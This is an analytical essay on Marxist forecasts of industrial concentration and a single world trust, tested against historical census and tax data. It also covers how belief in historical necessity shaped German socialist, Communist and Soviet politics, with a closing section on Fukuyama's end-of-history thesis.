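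Trades with many small firms cannot easily form a cartel. Hilferding expected profits in these trades to fall until the owners earned no more than a manager's salary. Lower profits would intensify competition until few enough firms survived to form a cartel or join an existing one. He concluded that this process had "no absolute limits" and would end in a general cartel, with a single body deciding how much every industry produced. Prices would become a bookkeeping device and money could disappear, but the owners would still be in conflict with everyone else over who got what.

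The argument depends on the third step. Hilferding recognised that an outsider with a better technique could challenge a cartel. He also recognised that only some cartels are strongly protected against this, either because they control a natural resource or because entry costs so much that only the banks could finance it. He assumed that banks would not finance a rival to a cartel in which they had an interest. Where entry is cheap, or someone else will finance it, a high cartel price attracts newcomers.

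The last step is also weaker than the earlier ones. About a decade before, Rosa Luxemburg, a revolutionary in the German socialist movement, had argued in *Reform or Revolution* that cartels could not spread through the whole economy. A cartel raises profits in one industry at the expense of another, so the gain cancels out once every important industry has one. In Hilferding's example, the industries that lost 5 billion could form a cartel and win it back. Most of the motive that carried the process from ore to iron would then be gone. Several giant cartels might still unite to stop fighting over prices, but Hilferding's argument does not show that they must. Later in his book, he accepted that a general cartel was economically conceivable but socially and politically impossible, because conflicts of interest would wreck it.

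### From national trusts to a world trust

Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of Germany's Social Democratic Party, reasoned in *Ultra-imperialism* (1914) that ruinous competition had driven great firms to form cartels, and that the war might similarly drive the great powers into "a federation of the strongest" that would give up the arms race (passage reproduced by the World Socialist Web Site). He called this possible new phase of capitalism ultra-imperialism. He thought socialists would still have to fight it, but that it would not threaten world peace. Kautsky said he had finished the essay several weeks before the First World War began. It appeared, with cuts and additions, on 11 September, six weeks into the war.

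New Left Review's editors describe Kautsky's essay as a confident prediction that such a war was impossible, made in the weeks when it broke out. The published wording is more cautious, perhaps because Kautsky revised it. He wrote only that the new phase was "not impossible" from a purely economic standpoint. In April 1915, in an article that Lenin later quoted, he still thought this phase conceivable but said there was too little basis to tell whether it could be achieved. He thought the war might crush its weak beginnings by inflaming national hatred.

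Kautsky's reputation has since recovered somewhat. Jacobin's *Kautsky Was Wrong. Then He Was Right* (2026) argues that the post-war order looked much like what he had described. The richest capitalist countries have kept the peace with each other since 1945 and cooperated closely on trade and defence. But a second world war came first, and these countries still have separate governments and thousands of competing companies. A federation can keep the peace without putting its members' companies under one owner, so the post-war order lends little support to the forecast of a world trust.

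Bukharin's *Imperialism and World Economy* treats war as one of the ways capital becomes concentrated. In his account, large firms absorb small ones, and trusts then absorb firms. Eventually the banks, the industrial combines and the state of each advanced country form something like one national trust. Competition fades inside the country and grows fiercer abroad, and strong national trusts begin to take over weaker ones by force. Bukharin counted Germany's occupation of Belgium as a merger of two similar businesses, and Britain's seizure of Egypt as a manufacturer's purchase of its supplier. The limit of the process was "a world trust, a single world state".

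In his *Preface to N. Bukharin's Pamphlet, Imperialism and the World Economy*, written in December 1915, Lenin had "no doubt" that development was heading towards a single world trust that would absorb all enterprises and all states. But he argued that the process involved so many economic, political and national conflicts that capitalism would "inevitably" break down and turn into its opposite long before one trust controlled the world. He accused Kautsky of dreaming about a peaceful future to avoid the struggles of the present.

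Lenin sensibly refused to extend a trend to its limit without asking how the trend would change the conditions it depended on, much as Popper later recommended. But he replaced the world trust with another endpoint, the breakdown of capitalism, and was as certain of it as a believer in the trust could have been. The survival of capitalism in the leading economies therefore counts against his forecast, but the absence of a world trust does not.

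### Bernstein's statistics and Luxemburg's reply

Eduard Bernstein (1899), himself a socialist, made the first serious test of the forecast in *Evolutionary Socialism*, where he compared German censuses to see whether small firms were disappearing. He wanted his party to work for gradual reform, and the answer mattered to him because many socialists expected large industry to absorb the rest. The table shows how many people worked in businesses of each size. The 1882 figure for the largest businesses is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

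| People in the business | Employees, 1882 | Employees, 1895 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2,457,950 | 3,056,318 | 24.3% |
| 6–10 | 500,097 | 833,409 | 66.6% |
| 11–50 | 891,623 | 1,620,848 | 81.8% |
| More than 50 | about 1.6 million | just over 3 million | 88.7% |

Germany's population grew by 13.5 per cent in those years, so employment in all four classes grew faster than the population. Bernstein conceded that the very smallest businesses were declining, but concluded that large industry was growing alongside small and medium firms rather than continuously absorbing them.

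He gave several reasons. In some wood, leather and metal trades, size brought little advantage. Bread factories were technically efficient, but bakeries survived because customers wanted bread from nearby, and the number of bakeries rose from 74,283 to 77,609. Large industry also helped small firms by making their materials cheaper and by releasing workers and capital that went into new businesses. Often large and small firms did not compete, because they made different things. Small workshops did not build large ships, for example. In farming, the trend was toward smaller holdings. Between 1884 and 1893, the number of Dutch farms of more than 50 hectares fell slightly, while the number of smaller farms rose.

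Bernstein's industrial figures show that small firms survived, but not that centralisation had stopped. The largest businesses grew fastest, and their share of the employees in the table rose from under 30 per cent to about 35 per cent, while the share of the smallest class fell from about 45 per cent to 36 per cent. There could be more small firms than ever even as they made up a shrinking part of the economy.

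Luxemburg replied that Marx's theory did not require small capitalists to disappear, or concentration to happen at any definite speed. She complained that, apart from the German comparison, Bernstein mostly compared different countries instead of following one country over time. Her main argument was that small firms try out new methods and open new industries, then large firms drive them out of business and new small firms take their place. The losses of small firms would show up in a rising minimum cost of doing business and in ever less time to profit from a new industry, but not necessarily in a falling number of firms.

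This explains Bernstein's table well. It also yields two testable predictions, although Luxemburg gave no figures for either. But her account no longer predicts a single owner. She held that small capitalists are an integral part of capitalism and can vanish only when it does, since a few giants on their own would let technical progress die away. She also expected cartels to "burst like soap bubbles" once markets became scarce and each firm preferred to take its chances alone. On her account, competition produces constant turnover beneath a layer of large firms for as long as capitalism lasts.

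Bernstein and Luxemburg also disagreed about what to count. Bernstein took the growing number of shareholders as evidence that the capitalist class was expanding. Luxemburg answered that an English sewing-thread trust with 12,300 shareholders was one capitalist unit, not 12,300 capitalists. The economist Ludwig von Mises, a critic of socialism, later complained in *The Marxian Theory of Concentration* that Marx had failed to distinguish between establishments, enterprises and fortunes. The distinction is useful even to people who reject the rest of Mises's case, because firms in the thread trust had merged while ownership had spread. Anyone who forecasts that everything will belong to "one" therefore has to specify whether they mean one establishment, one enterprise or one fortune.

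### A century of American tax records

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) provides better evidence, using tables that the US tax authority has published since 1918. The tables group corporations by size and give the number in each band, along with their assets, sales or profits. Kwon and colleagues digitised the older volumes and estimated how much the largest 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of corporations held. They had to estimate how sizes were spread within each band because the tables do not list individual companies. They checked the result by adding up the top bands, and the two methods agreed almost perfectly.

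Between 1931 and 2018, the top 1 per cent of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70 to 97 per cent. The share of the top 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. The top 1 per cent's share of sales was lower but also rose, from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018. The timing differed between industries, as the top 1 per cent's average asset shares in three decades show.

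| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

These percentages could be misleading if thousands of tiny companies had joined the records, because the top 1 per cent would then contain more companies and hold more assets without any real change in business. Kwon and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the top 1 per cent *within* the top 10 per cent. In a Pareto distribution, which describes many populations with a few very large members, the top fraction *p* holds a share of

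*p*^(1 − 1/*k*),

where *k* describes how quickly large firms become rare. Dividing the share of the top 1 per cent by that of the top 10 per cent gives 0.1^(1 − 1/*k*), whatever the number of firms. This measure rose too.

A rougher check uses their counts of companies to compare groups of similar size. The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930, so the top 1 per cent was about 4,600 companies, which held around 70 per cent of assets. In 2010 it had about 5.8 million, so the top 0.1 per cent was about 5,800 companies, which held around 88 per cent. The share held by the largest companies, very roughly 5,000 of them, therefore rose by well over ten percentage points, which is less than the jump from 47 to 88 per cent suggests.

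Marx also seems to have been right about much of the cause. The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), reports that concentration is higher where businesses have large fixed costs, which favour large-scale production. International trade cannot explain the whole trend, because American trade did not expand in the first half of the twentieth century, when manufacturing was already becoming more concentrated. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Ma works, growing economies of scale fit the long-run pattern better than globalisation or changes in regulation do.

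The trend extends beyond the United States. In *Business Concentration around the World*, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) collected long-run records from ten other advanced market economies. In the countries with sales data, the top 1 per cent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 per cent by the 2010s. But the largest 1 per cent of employers kept a nearly constant share of workers, about half, throughout the twentieth century. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms grew by automating instead of hiring. If so, Bernstein's method of counting employees would have missed most of the later concentration, though it detected some in his own day.

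None of this shows that ownership is converging on a single firm. Even if the top 0.1 per cent of American corporations owned every corporate asset in the country, that group would contain about 5,800 firms. Its share can approach 100 per cent while the number of firms in it increases, and that number grew more than twelvefold in eighty years. Kwon and colleagues also note that studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. There may be large benefits to being big and much smaller ones to being gigantic. They decline to forecast whether concentration will keep rising, and call the answer "not obvious".

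### What kept the trend from finishing

New industries are much of the reason that no single trust has formed. In the 1950s the top 1 per cent of manufacturers already held 70 per cent of their sector's assets, while the top 1 per cent in services held 46 per cent. The number of service corporations rose from 55,000 in 1950 to almost 2.3 million in 2010. Services had been a small part of the economy in Marx's day, so concentration had to begin again there, and it is now far advanced in that sector too.

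A single owner may never emerge if new industries appear often enough. Suppose an industry takes 60 years to fall under one firm, and a major new industry appears every 20 years. At any time, about three industries will still have competing firms. If consolidation takes only 5 years, as Luxemburg's shrinking interval would eventually imply, no industry will have competing firms for 15 of every 20 years. Even then, a different firm might own each industry, and one would have to absorb the others to form a world trust.

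Marx knew that inventions could bring new competitors. He wrote that newly formed capital serves particularly to exploit inventions and discoveries, and in *Capital*, volume III, part III, he added that centralisation would soon bring capitalism down if other tendencies did not have a "continuous decentralising effect". He could not know which inventions would come, or how many new industries they would create. Popper's growth-of-knowledge argument applies directly, because whether and when a single world trust emerges depends on those inventions.

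Antitrust law mattered mostly when an industry was close to monopoly, and did not stop the general rise in concentration. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which had controlled most American oil refining, into 34 companies, but concentration across the economy went on rising for the next century. As Ma and colleagues point out, antitrust law targets anti-competitive behaviour, not size. A rental company with a near-monopoly in one neighbourhood may have more market power than most branches of a national chain. But antitrust authorities do try to stop an industry's last few competitors from merging, which can prevent a monopoly even where concentration has been rising.

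Governments in the First World War took control of much of their national economies, as Bukharin's theory of national trusts would suggest, but the fighting also cut business ties across borders. After the Second World War, the Allies broke up IG Farben, the combine that had dominated the German chemical industry, instead of absorbing it. This went against Bukharin's expectation that military victory would unite capital on an ever larger scale.

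The Russian Revolution of 1917 fits Lenin's version only in part. It came less than two years after the preface and long before any world trust, but it happened in a largely peasant country. It eventually put almost all of the country's industry under a single owner, the state, because a party had seized power and not because competition had left one firm standing. In the United States and Western Europe, where capital was more concentrated, capitalism survived and concentration continued. The later statistics cannot show whether extreme concentration makes revolution more likely, because Ma and colleagues deliberately chose market economies and so left out countries where a revolution had abolished the market.

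### Was Marx a historicist?

Marx's defenders say that he described tendencies, and that Popper mistook them for prophecies. Two letters about Russia are their best evidence.

In 1877 Marx drafted a reply to an article in the Russian journal *Otechestvenniye Zapiski*, whose author, Nikolai Mikhailovsky, had taken *Capital* to imply that every country must pass through capitalism. Marx objected that he had only sketched the origins of capitalism in Western Europe, and that Mikhailovsky had turned this into a theory of the path that fate imposes on every people. He used ancient Rome to show that similar events in different surroundings had led to different results. Roman peasants lost their land, as English peasants did much later, but they became an idle crowd instead of wage workers, and the economy came to depend on slavery. Marx never sent the letter, and Engels found it among his papers.

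In 1881 the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked Marx whether the peasant commune, in which villagers held land jointly, was bound to perish. Marx replied that he had expressly restricted the "historical inevitability" of the process described in *Capital* to Western Europe. The book gave no reasons for or against the commune's survival, and he had come to believe the commune could be the starting point for Russia's renewal if people removed the harmful influences attacking it.

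The letters show that Marx did not believe all societies must follow the same path. In them he also compares cases and asks which conditions made the difference, as Popper thought a social scientist should. But the letters are mainly about whether a country must *enter* capitalism. The forecast of centralisation and revolution concerns countries that are already capitalist, and Marx did not withdraw it. In the 1877 draft he repeated that capitalist production creates its own negation with the necessity of a natural process.

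The passage on decentralising effects in the third volume of *Capital* supports the defence better, because it concerns capitalism itself. If centralisation is one tendency among several, the persistence of many firms does not contradict Marx. However, a forecast based on opposing tendencies has little content without an estimate of their relative strength, because both a wave of mergers and a wave of new firms would fit it. Marx gave no such estimate, yet he was sure how the struggle would end.

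Marx's own words therefore support two readings. As an economist of centralisation, he identified a mechanism, listed forces that oppose it and predicted the growing weight of large firms, a prediction that has held up for a century. His chapter on the historical tendency of accumulation is historicist in Popper's sense, because it treats the outcome of the same mechanism as certain. The economics gave little help to readers who wanted to know whether to organise a revolution or wait for one, and many of them turned to the prophecy.

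## How belief in historical necessity shaped socialist politics

If socialism is certain to come, it is unclear why anyone should go to prison for it. Molyneux, a British Marxist, asked in a 1995 essay how history can follow laws if revolutionary activity is also vital. By then, socialist parties had been acting on conflicting answers for a century. Some concluded that they should wait, others that they should hurry, and the German Communists came to see Hitler's victory as a stage on the way to their own.

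### A revolutionary party that did not make revolutions

In October 1891 the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) met at Erfurt and adopted the *Erfurt Programme*. It opens with the forecast that economic development destroys small businesses "by a necessity of nature". Another translation, *The Erfurt Program*, uses the weaker word "invariably", but in both the party treats the forecast as certain. The SPD gave itself the task of showing workers the "inherent necessity" of their goals. The rest of the document lists reforms that an ordinary parliament could pass, including votes for women, an eight-hour day and free medical care.

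The programme does not explain how its reforms would lead to the end of capitalism. Kautsky, who drafted the theoretical half, preferred to leave this out. In a passage reproduced in the Blanqui Archive's *Critical assessments*, he recalled opposing a proposal to add measures to speed up the change to socialism. Although he was certain that socialism would come, he thought the party could not lay out a definite road through conditions of which it had "only a dim presentiment".

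Karl Kautsky argued in an 1893 article that the working class was bound to keep growing in numbers and strength, so its victory was inevitable. He thought socialists could no more create the revolution than their opponents could prevent it. The article, which he reprinted in *The Road to Power* (1909), gave this position its classic wording when it called the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) "a revolutionary party, but not a revolution-making party".

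Kautsky also had practical reasons for caution. Modern armies were far better armed than any crowd. The ruling class was growing weaker and more nervous, and he thought its politicians hoped for an outrage that would let them crush the socialists while they still could. In 1878, after two attempts on the German emperor's life, Bismarck pushed through an anti-socialist law that lasted twelve years. In 1886 a bomb in Chicago turned the American public against a labour movement that had been growing fast. Kautsky concluded that socialists should avoid provoking a fight until they were strong enough to win it quickly.

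This strategy was sensible if waiting would strengthen the party, and for years it seemed to. The SPD won more than two million votes in 1898, three million in 1903 and four million in 1912, when it became the largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament. But the emperor appointed the chancellor, so even a majority of seats would not have let the party govern. Marxist Left Review's *Kautsky*, a hostile account, points out that the socialists needed a political revolution before a parliamentary majority could do much for them, and that they had no clear idea what the party should do during one.

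Dieter Groh, a historian of the German Social Democratic Party, called its outlook "revolutionary waiting". In *La grève de masse, arme politique de la social-démocratie allemande en 1905/1906* (1974), he defined it as a mixture of political caution, hope for a revolution and revolutionary talk. People who held this outlook recruited members, campaigned and defended workers' interests within the existing state, but they did not ask how a revolutionary situation comes about or how to prepare for one.

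The Russian revolution of 1905 made this outlook harder to maintain. German workers struck that year on an unprecedented scale, and many party members wanted a mass strike for equal voting rights in the German states. In May the congress of the socialist trade unions condemned even propaganda for such a strike. In September the party congress passed a resolution, written by the party's leader, August Bebel, that accepted the mass strike as a possible weapon. In November and December crowds in Saxony marched, against their leaders' wishes, to recover the equal suffrage that the state had abolished in 1896. Groh thought a strike there had some chance of success because much of the middle class favoured reform and the government had admitted that the voting system was faulty.

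The party's national leaders persuaded the Saxon leaders that a mass strike was impossible. In Prussia they moved their own protest meetings from a Tuesday to Sunday, 21 January 1906, which removed the risk that a meeting would turn into a strike. In February Bebel told the union leaders that the party would lead a mass strike if one broke out spontaneously, and the union leaders promised only not to sabotage it. Prussia, the largest German state, kept weighting each man's vote by the tax he paid until the revolution of November 1918.

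Much of this caution came from practical risks and had little to do with theories of history. Police in Dresden had attacked demonstrators with swords, and the chancellor had told Saxony's prime minister to use the army if necessary. The unions had members, funds and buildings to lose, and a strike without the unions would have failed. Luxemburg also believed that capitalism was heading for collapse, yet she wanted more mass strikes, so the belief cannot explain the leaders' decision by itself. Groh gave it a supporting role, which seems right. It made the results of particular decisions look historically inevitable, and so made alternatives easier to reject. Leaders who were sure of winning later could regard each missed opportunity as only a delay.

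By 1909 Kautsky thought the situation had changed and expected perhaps a decade of battles for power. Yet when Luxemburg called for mass strikes over the Prussian suffrage in 1910, he argued for wearing the enemy down instead.

On 3 August 1914, with Germany already at war, the deputies of the German Social Democratic Party decided by 78 votes to 14 to support the government's request for war loans. The next day all of them, including the 14 who had been opposed, voted for the loans in the Reichstag. The party that expected to inherit the state had helped it finance a war that killed about two million German soldiers, and the party split during that war.

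Belief in historical necessity explains little of this vote. Many deputies accepted that Germany was defending itself against tsarist Russia, and the party feared a new ban so much that two of its leaders had taken its cash to Zurich a few days earlier. French socialists, whose party was less attached to Kautsky's theory, also supported their government. Marxists led both the Serbian and Russian parties, yet Serbia's two socialist deputies opposed war credits and the Russian Social Democrats walked out of parliament rather than vote for them. The belief probably mattered more in the preceding decade. The SPD had passed resolutions against war, but its leaders had never prepared members for the illegal action that stopping one would have required.

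### Popper in Vienna, 1919

Belief in historical necessity could also give socialists a reason to hurry. In the spring of 1919 Popper, aged sixteen, became a communist for two or three months. He recalled in *Unended Quest* that unarmed young socialists in Vienna, urged on by communists, then tried to help some communists escape from the central police station. Police opened fire and killed several of the demonstrators.

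The shooting left Popper horrified at the police, but also at himself. Marxist theory, as he had learned it, required people to intensify the class struggle so that socialism would come sooner, and it justified the victims of that struggle on the grounds that capitalism would claim more. Watkins (1997), in a memoir of Popper for the British Academy, says the shooting turned him against Marxism more than against the police. Popper later reduced the Marxist argument to a prophecy combined with an unspoken moral law, "Help to bring about the inevitable!"

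The calculation that shocked Popper depends heavily on how certain the forecast is. Suppose capitalism causes 1,000 deaths a year, and an uprising would kill 5,000 people but bring socialism ten years early. If the uprising is certain to succeed and socialism ends these deaths, it prevents 10,000 deaths, for a net saving of 5,000 lives. If it has a one in two chance of success, the expected number of deaths it prevents is 5,000, the same as the number it causes. At any lower chance, it would be expected to kill more people than it saves. Popper asked himself whether science could ever support such a calculation, and concluded that he had claimed knowledge he did not have.

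The experience helps to explain why Popper dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to victims of the belief in historical laws. Marcuse observed that the dedication brings political violence into a book about social theory, and that Popper treats a tendency to violence as part of the theories he attacks. The pre-war SPD fits that view poorly, because its leaders believed firmly in historical laws and used that belief to argue for avoiding bloodshed.

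Popper thought the belief could also do harm by leading socialists to adopt bad strategies. *The Open Society*, a chapter on his work from UCL's digital press, reports that in the 1930s he privately blamed Marxism for German and Austrian socialist policies that helped Hitler. He kept quiet at the time because he did not want to weaken Hitler's opponents.

### "Social fascism" and the rise of Hitler

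The Communist International, or Comintern, directed the world's Communist parties from Moscow. Its congress in the summer of 1928 divided the years since the First World War into three periods. In the first, which lasted until 1923, revolution had threatened capitalism, and in the second capitalism had recovered. The congress predicted that in the "Third Period", which was now beginning, capitalism would fall into a final crisis and workers would turn to revolution.

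On this timetable, workers were about to revolt, so Communists concluded that the Social Democrats, who kept workers loyal to parliament, were capitalism's most important support. Stalin wrote in 1924 that Social Democracy and fascism were not opposites but twins. In 1929 the Comintern's executive adopted the term "social fascism" for Social Democracy.

The German Communist Party (KPD) acted on this line for four years. In August 1931 it joined the Nazis and other nationalists in a referendum to dissolve Prussia's parliament, where the Social Democrats led the government. About 37 per cent of eligible voters supported dissolution, but the law required half. Two months later the Communist deputy Hermann Remmele told the Reichstag that a fascist government would exhaust itself sooner than any other. In November 1932 Communists and Nazis worked together in a strike on Berlin's public transport,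 days before a national election.

The table gives the three parties' shares of the vote in the two national elections of 1932.

| Party | July 1932 | November 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Nazis | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| Social Democrats | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Communists | 14.3% | 16.9% |

The Communists gained votes in November while the Nazis and the Social Democrats lost them, so Communist leaders could read the result as a sign that their timetable was correct. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Communists called for a general strike, but the Social Democratic leaders, after years of Communist attacks, did not join it. Within weeks the police had arrested thousands of Communists, including the party's leader, Ernst Thälmann. On 1 April the Comintern's executive declared that Hitler's dictatorship was speeding up the revolution by destroying workers' illusions about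 democracy and freeing them from Social Democratic influence.

An alliance might not have stopped Hitler. The two workers' parties together won 35.9 per cent of the vote in July and 37.3 per cent in November. In November that was more than the Nazis won, but well short of a majority. Hindenburg, who disliked both parties, chose the chancellor. An alliance could have strengthened resistance outside parliament, but nobody can say whether that would have been enough.

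The Communists also had reasons to hate the Social Democrats that did not come from theory. In 1919 soldiers serving a Social Democratic government murdered Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, founders of the KPD. In May 1929 Berlin's police, under a Social Democratic chief, killed about thirty people after the government banned street demonstrations. By 1932 most Communists were unemployed, while many Social Democrats still had jobs and unions to protect. The Social Democrats were hostile in return, and they too compared their rivals to Nazis.

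Moscow's interests explain even more. Stalin was using the new line to defeat Bukharin, who had led the Comintern and opposed such a sharp turn. The Soviet government also distrusted the SPD because it favoured close relations with France and Britain. The KPD's leaders at first refused to support the Prussian referendum, then backed it on Comintern orders. In 1935 the Comintern told Communists to ally with Social Democrats against fascism. Its leaders still believed that capitalism was doomed, so that belief alone cannot explain the earlier policy.

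The belief explains why the policy seemed safe better than fear of Moscow does. Fear could make a German Communist obey, but it gave no reason to think that a Nazi government would be brief. That expectation came from the theory that fascism was capitalism's last defence before its collapse. The declaration of April 1933 may have been partly an attempt to save face, but Remmele had said much the same before the defeat.

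### Benjamin on swimming with the tide

Walter Benjamin, a German critic living as a refugee in France, wrote about these defeats a few months before his death. Benjamin (1940), in *On the Concept of History*, argued that nothing had corrupted German workers so much as the opinion that "they were swimming with the tide". They took technical progress for the current, and came to think of factory work itself as a political achievement. The Social Democrats believed that progress belonged to humanity as a whole, that it had no end and that nothing could stop it. Benjamin thought fascism owed part of its success to opponents who greeted it as a historical norm in the name of progress. (By "historicism" he meant the historians' kind, and he criticised that as well.)

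Benjamin's criticism is stronger for the years before 1914, when the Social Democratic Party was growing at almost every election, than for 1932. On 20 July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed Prussia's Social Democratic ministers from office. The ministers went to court and the unions did not call a strike, although a general strike had defeated a military coup in 1920. This response fits Benjamin's diagnosis well, but unemployment and the army also help explain it. Most workers had jobs in 1920, while in 1932 more than five million Germans were out of work and employers could easily have replaced strikers. The ministers also doubted that their police could defeat the army. Benjamin offered no evidence about what ordinary workers believed, and by 1932 few of them can have felt that history was moving in their favour.

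Benjamin's criticism of faith in historical necessity also applies to Communists, although he named only Social Democrats. Communists who treated Hitler's government as a short stage before the revolution trusted in that necessity even more than Kautsky did.

### Communism by 1980

Soviet leaders eventually set a date for the arrival of communism. On 31 October 1961 the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, led by Nikita Khrushchev, adopted a new programme. The party promised to overtake the United States in production per head by 1970 and to build a communist society "in the main" by 1980, with free housing and public transport and enough goods for everyone. The programme ends with the pledge that "the present generation of Soviet people shall live in communism".

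By setting dates, the programme made it possible to test Marxist theory. Two years later, Jordan argued that Marxism-Leninism claimed the kind of knowledge of society that should produce successful predictions, so its predictions were a crucial test of that claim. Earlier Marxists had mostly avoided such a test by leaving the timing open.

The Soviet Communist Party took its goal of communism from Marxist theory, but it set the date by extending a trend. It planned to multiply industrial output by six in twenty years, which requires growth of about 9.4 per cent a year. According to official statistics, Soviet industry had grown by more than 10 per cent a year in the 1950s, so the target may have looked modest. But much of that growth came from moving peasants into factories and investing an unusually large share of national income, and neither could keep increasing for long. The planners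 had projected a trend without asking what sustained it, which is the mistake Popper warned against.

| Annual output | 1980 target | 1980 result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) | 2,700–3,000 | about 1,290 |
| Steel (million tonnes) | 250 | about 148 |

Soviet electricity output more than quadrupled between 1960 and 1980, and tens of millions of people moved into new flats. These results would have been respectable if the government had not set higher targets. People joked that it had promised communism for 1980 and delivered the Olympic Games. The country had not overtaken the United States, food was often scarce and housing was not free.

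In June 1962, seven months after promising abundance, the Soviet government raised the price of meat and butter by between a quarter and a third. Workers in the city of Novocherkassk went on strike, and soldiers shot more than twenty people dead. Khrushchev's government also pressed farmers to give up private animals and closed thousands of churches, partly because private farming and religion were supposed to disappear under communism. Khrushchev lost power in 1964. His successors began to speak of "developed socialism", a long stage that had to come before communism, and in 1986, five years before the Soviet Union ended, the party removed the dates from its programme.

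Khrushchev had several reasons to promise communism by a set date. He wanted to discredit the rivals who had tried to remove him in 1957. China's leaders had suggested in 1958 that their communes might reach communism early, which challenged Soviet leadership of the movement. The launch of the first satellite in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin's space flight in April 1961 had made Soviet technology look unbeatable. The party had believed in the coming of communism since 1917 without setting a timetable like this one, and it kept the belief after dropping the timetable. Politics and a run of good growth figures therefore explain the date better than the belief does. The belief mattered because it made communism the natural thing to promise. A government that only wanted higher living standards could have set lower targets for meat and housing without promising to reach history's final stage.

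### Whether an inevitable outcome leaves a reason to act

Georgi Plekhanov, often called the father of Russian Marxism, denied that belief in historical necessity was a reason for inaction. Critics had compared Marxists to people who form a party to bring about a lunar eclipse. In *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), Plekhanov replied that human action, which plays no part in causing an eclipse, is one of the causes of a revolution.

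He made the point with simple algebra. Suppose an event *A* will happen once a set of circumstances *S* is complete, and the forecast of *A* counts my own work, *a*, as part of *S*. If I hear that *A* is inevitable and stop working, only *S* − *a* remains. Someone else may take my place, and then *A* happens on time. If nobody does, *A* may happen late, incompletely or not at all.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a similar answer in *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, where, as Left Voice recounts, he argued that revolution is inevitable because of what rational people will do. In a 1986 paper on historical inevitability and human agency, he distinguished outcomes that will happen *whatever* people do from those that will happen *because of* what they do. A far stronger army may be certain to beat a weaker one, but only because its soldiers will fight. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism,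 Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) adds that Marxist claims about causes need not be deterministic, since "X causes Y" often describes a probability. That reading makes the theory easier to defend but removes the certainty that comforted its followers.

Shaw, in a critical essay, found Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory and the whole issue largely irrelevant to Marxism. Plekhanov's argument that an event results from a sum of forces, including people's own actions, does not depend on free will. It shows that "this is inevitable" does not imply "everyone may rest", because if everyone rests, the event may not happen.

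Even if a revolution is historically necessary, it does not follow that any particular person must take part. Suppose it needs a million active supporters and 1.2 million are ready. If one stays at home because the others are enough, the revolution still happens. If 300,000 reason the same way, it fails. A supporter who is sure that enough others will act needs another reason to join them, such as wanting the change to come sooner or thinking it unfair to leave the danger to others. Plekhanov expected such people to act anyway, because they passionately wanted to. He cited the Puritans, who believed in predestination and were more energetic than any other party in seventeenth-century England. Certainty can keep people going through prison and defeat, which helps a persecuted movement.

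Plekhanov's argument should have worried the SPD's leaders more than its ordinary members. The party had about a million members in 1914, and no other organisation could have replaced it. When its leaders held back a strike in 1906, they withdrew a very large part of *S*.

Kautsky could have accepted all of this and still waited. He argued that if socialists organised now and fought later, they would win with fewer losses. Suppose a party has a 40 per cent chance of winning a decisive struggle today and would have a 70 per cent chance in ten years. It should wait, provided that it will still be able to fight. But if there is an even chance that a war or a dictatorship will destroy the party first, waiting gives it only a 35 per cent chance, and it should fight now. People who are certain of eventual victory have no reason to count that risk, because they believe no defeat is final. Plekhanov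 and Cohen do not address the mistake of ignoring it, which both the SPD before 1914 and the KPD before 1933 were in danger of making.

A Marxist could give up the certainty that socialism would follow capitalism. Draper (1947), an American Marxist, defended the view that capitalism might instead give way to something else, such as rule by a new bureaucracy. Other Marxists accused his party of abandoning Marxism, and some suggested that its view left no reason to go on fighting. The opposite conclusion is at least as reasonable, since people who think they could lose for good have more reason to fight well.

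Plekhanov and Lenin both believed that socialism was bound to come, but they disagreed about when Russian socialists should take power. In 1917 Plekhanov opposed the Bolshevik seizure of power because he thought Russian capitalism had not developed far enough for socialism. Lenin, who had learned much of his Marxism from Plekhanov, seized power anyway, expecting revolutions in richer countries to help Russia.

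## Fukuyama's end of history and the policies that followed it

In 1988, two years after the Soviet Communist Party removed the dates for communism from its programme, the American policy analyst Francis Fukuyama proposed a different last stage of history. Keane (1999), in *On the road to Utopia?*, recounts that Fukuyama, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had read a speech in which the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, supported the view that socialism means competition. Fukuyama telephoned a friend and said that if this was true, "we've reached the end of history". He soon became deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff, and he developed the remark into a lecture, an essay and a best-selling book. The slogan covered several claims of different strength, and some have held up better than others.

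### Liberal democracy as the final ideal

In *Have We Reached the End of History?*, Fukuyama (1989) suggested that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with liberal democracy as "the final form of human government". The journal *The National Interest* published the essay that summer. Fukuyama called a state liberal if it protects a universal right to freedom through law, and democratic if it exists only with the consent of the governed. He expected events, including wars and terrorism, to continue.

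Fukuyama took the idea of an end of history from Hegel, as interpreted by Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who taught in Paris in the 1930s. Kojève held that history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena. He thought nobody could improve on the French Revolution's principles of liberty and equality, and that everything since, including two world wars, had only spread them to more people and places.

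Fukuyama tested Kojève's claim by asking whether human life had any "contradictions" that liberalism could not resolve but another system could. He thought fascism had lost its appeal with the defeats of 1945. Communists had pointed to the conflict between capital and labour, but he believed that the West had largely settled it and that the Soviet elite no longer took Marxism seriously. In his view, only Islam offered a religious state as an alternative, and it attracted few non-Muslims, while most nationalists had no programme beyond independence. He conceded that new ideologies or previously unnoticed contradictions might still appear.

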